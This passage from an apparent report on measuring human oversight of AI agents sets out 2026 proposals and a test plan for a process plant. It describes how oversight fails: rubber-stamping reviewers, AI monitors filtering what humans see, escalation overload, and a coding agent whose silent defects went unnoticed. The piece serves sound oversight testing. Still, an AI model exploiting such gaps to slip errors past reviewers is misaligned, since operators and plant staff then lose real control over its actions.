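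The ratings are opinions, however, and a single total for the plant would tempt managers to let a knowledgeable engineer make up for a helpless operator. The score was designed for cars, so it also needs to be validated again for plants, where responsibility is spread over shifts, contractors and years of earlier decisions. A low rating is a reason to run one of the other tests, which are still needed when the rating is high.

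### Proposals from 2026

Several papers from 2026 propose monitoring oversight continuously, using records that firms already have or could easily keep. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements whose reviewers lack the practical capacity for independent judgement. They suggest that firms track review time, override and escalation rates, the quality of overrides, near-miss reports and the detection of planted errors, and check afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

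| Record | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | None, although the agent is known to make errors | The sample may contain no bad proposals |
| Review time | Shorter than a competent check takes | Operators can wait before clicking |
| Escalations | Operators never refer a case to anyone | The crew may be able to settle its own cases |
| Near misses | No reports for months | People may be afraid to report them |
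| Time of discovery | Most errors surface after a valve has moved | Better monitoring finds more late errors |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing its proposals, even if the procedure requires review. This is right in the long run, but if one proposal in 200 is bad, a batch of 200 will contain no bad ones 37% of the time. A complete lack of overrides becomes strong evidence that the operator is not reviewing only after about 600 proposals, or 60 shifts at ten proposals a shift.

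Escalating more actions to a human reviewer does not always make a system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%. Beyond that point, extra requests make the reviewer more likely to approve a harmful action. This result comes from a model, not from tests on people, so it is a reason to look for such a peak in a plant but does not show where the peak would be.

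*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discover each defect in an AI's work during review, after review but before use, or in use. For the column, these stages would be before approval, after approval but before the valve moves, and after the process has reacted. If more of the errors are found at the last stage over time, this suggests that review is weakening, provided staff look equally hard for errors at every stage.

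*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues for measuring the whole oversight chain, because AI monitors now determine much of what human reviewers see. Suppose engineers plant 100 faults, the monitoring software passes 90 to the operator, and she catches 81. She catches 90% of the faults she sees, but 19 of the original 100 get through. The paper also proposes measuring how long companies take to review and fix a problem, since a surge of flags can overwhelm reviewers. It reports that nobody had yet run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who work downstream of AI monitors at these companies.

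Asking operators how carefully they check cannot replace these tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes how well people think they checked (perceived oversight) from what they visibly did and from whether they found and dealt with a planted defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them.

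These proposals mostly concern software, AI companies or AI in general, so applying them to a plant means extrapolating. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, notes that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have been done under simulated conditions. The Siemens experiment comes closest to a detection test at an industrial site, but it compared two displays and did not test the factory's everyday oversight.

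### A test plan for the column

Suppose the column's agent makes small feed changes by itself and sends larger ones for approval. Fifteen operators in five crews share the work, and the plant has a simulator. The pass marks below are judgements for this example, and a plant where worse accidents are possible should set stricter ones.

| Test | When | Pass mark | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
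| Planted faults | 181 a year, about one a month per operator, mixed with as many proposals known to be good | At most 4 faults missed, and at most 10% of the good proposals rejected | A second person must agree to every large feed change |
| Stop drill | Twice a year for each crew, once at night | The crew withdraws the agent without asking anyone and keeps the simulated pressure below 1.30 bar | The agent stays off during that crew's shifts until the crew passes |
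| Tracing audit | 20 logged actions every quarter | A named person can explain each action and show how they could have changed it | The plant accepts no model updates until it has closed the gap |
| Tracking test | Before each model update goes live | The final action follows the changed priority in every safety case and in 18 of 20 runs elsewhere | The previous version stays in use |
| With and without the overseer | 40 simulated faults, before start-up and then every year | Fewer serious outcomes with operator and agent together than with the agent alone | The plant redesigns the approval step or removes it |

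In the stop drill, the simulated pressure starts at 1.10 bar and rises by 0.01 bar a minute, which gives the crew 20 minutes before it reaches 1.30 bar. At least a third of the planted faults should be omissions. The influence score has no pass mark, because a reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would pass. If the score falls sharply, an engineer should review a sample of accepted proposals.

A failed planted-fault test also affects the plant's safety calculations. If the firm has assumed that the operator will catch nine in ten of the agent's errors, it should drop that assumption until it has better evidence, and restrict the agent further if the remaining risk is too high. Removing the approval step after a failed comparison can be justified, because a step that adds nothing takes up the operator's time and gives the firm someone to blame. The firm would have to replace it with tighter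 limits, another instrument or a conventional controller.

The plan takes about 115 staff hours a year, less than a tenth of one full-time job, excluding preparation and the tracking tests. This assumes three minutes for each proposal, an hour for each drill with three people, half an hour for each audited action and 20 minutes for each simulated fault. A firm that finds this too expensive should also reconsider relying on the operator's approval.

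The firm should write down the consequences of each failure before the first test, when nobody yet knows which crew or vendor they will affect. Someone whose pay does not depend on output should decide when to restore a permission the agent has lost. Managers should see results by crew, and only a trainer should see individual misses, because 12 planted faults a year are far too few to judge an individual by.
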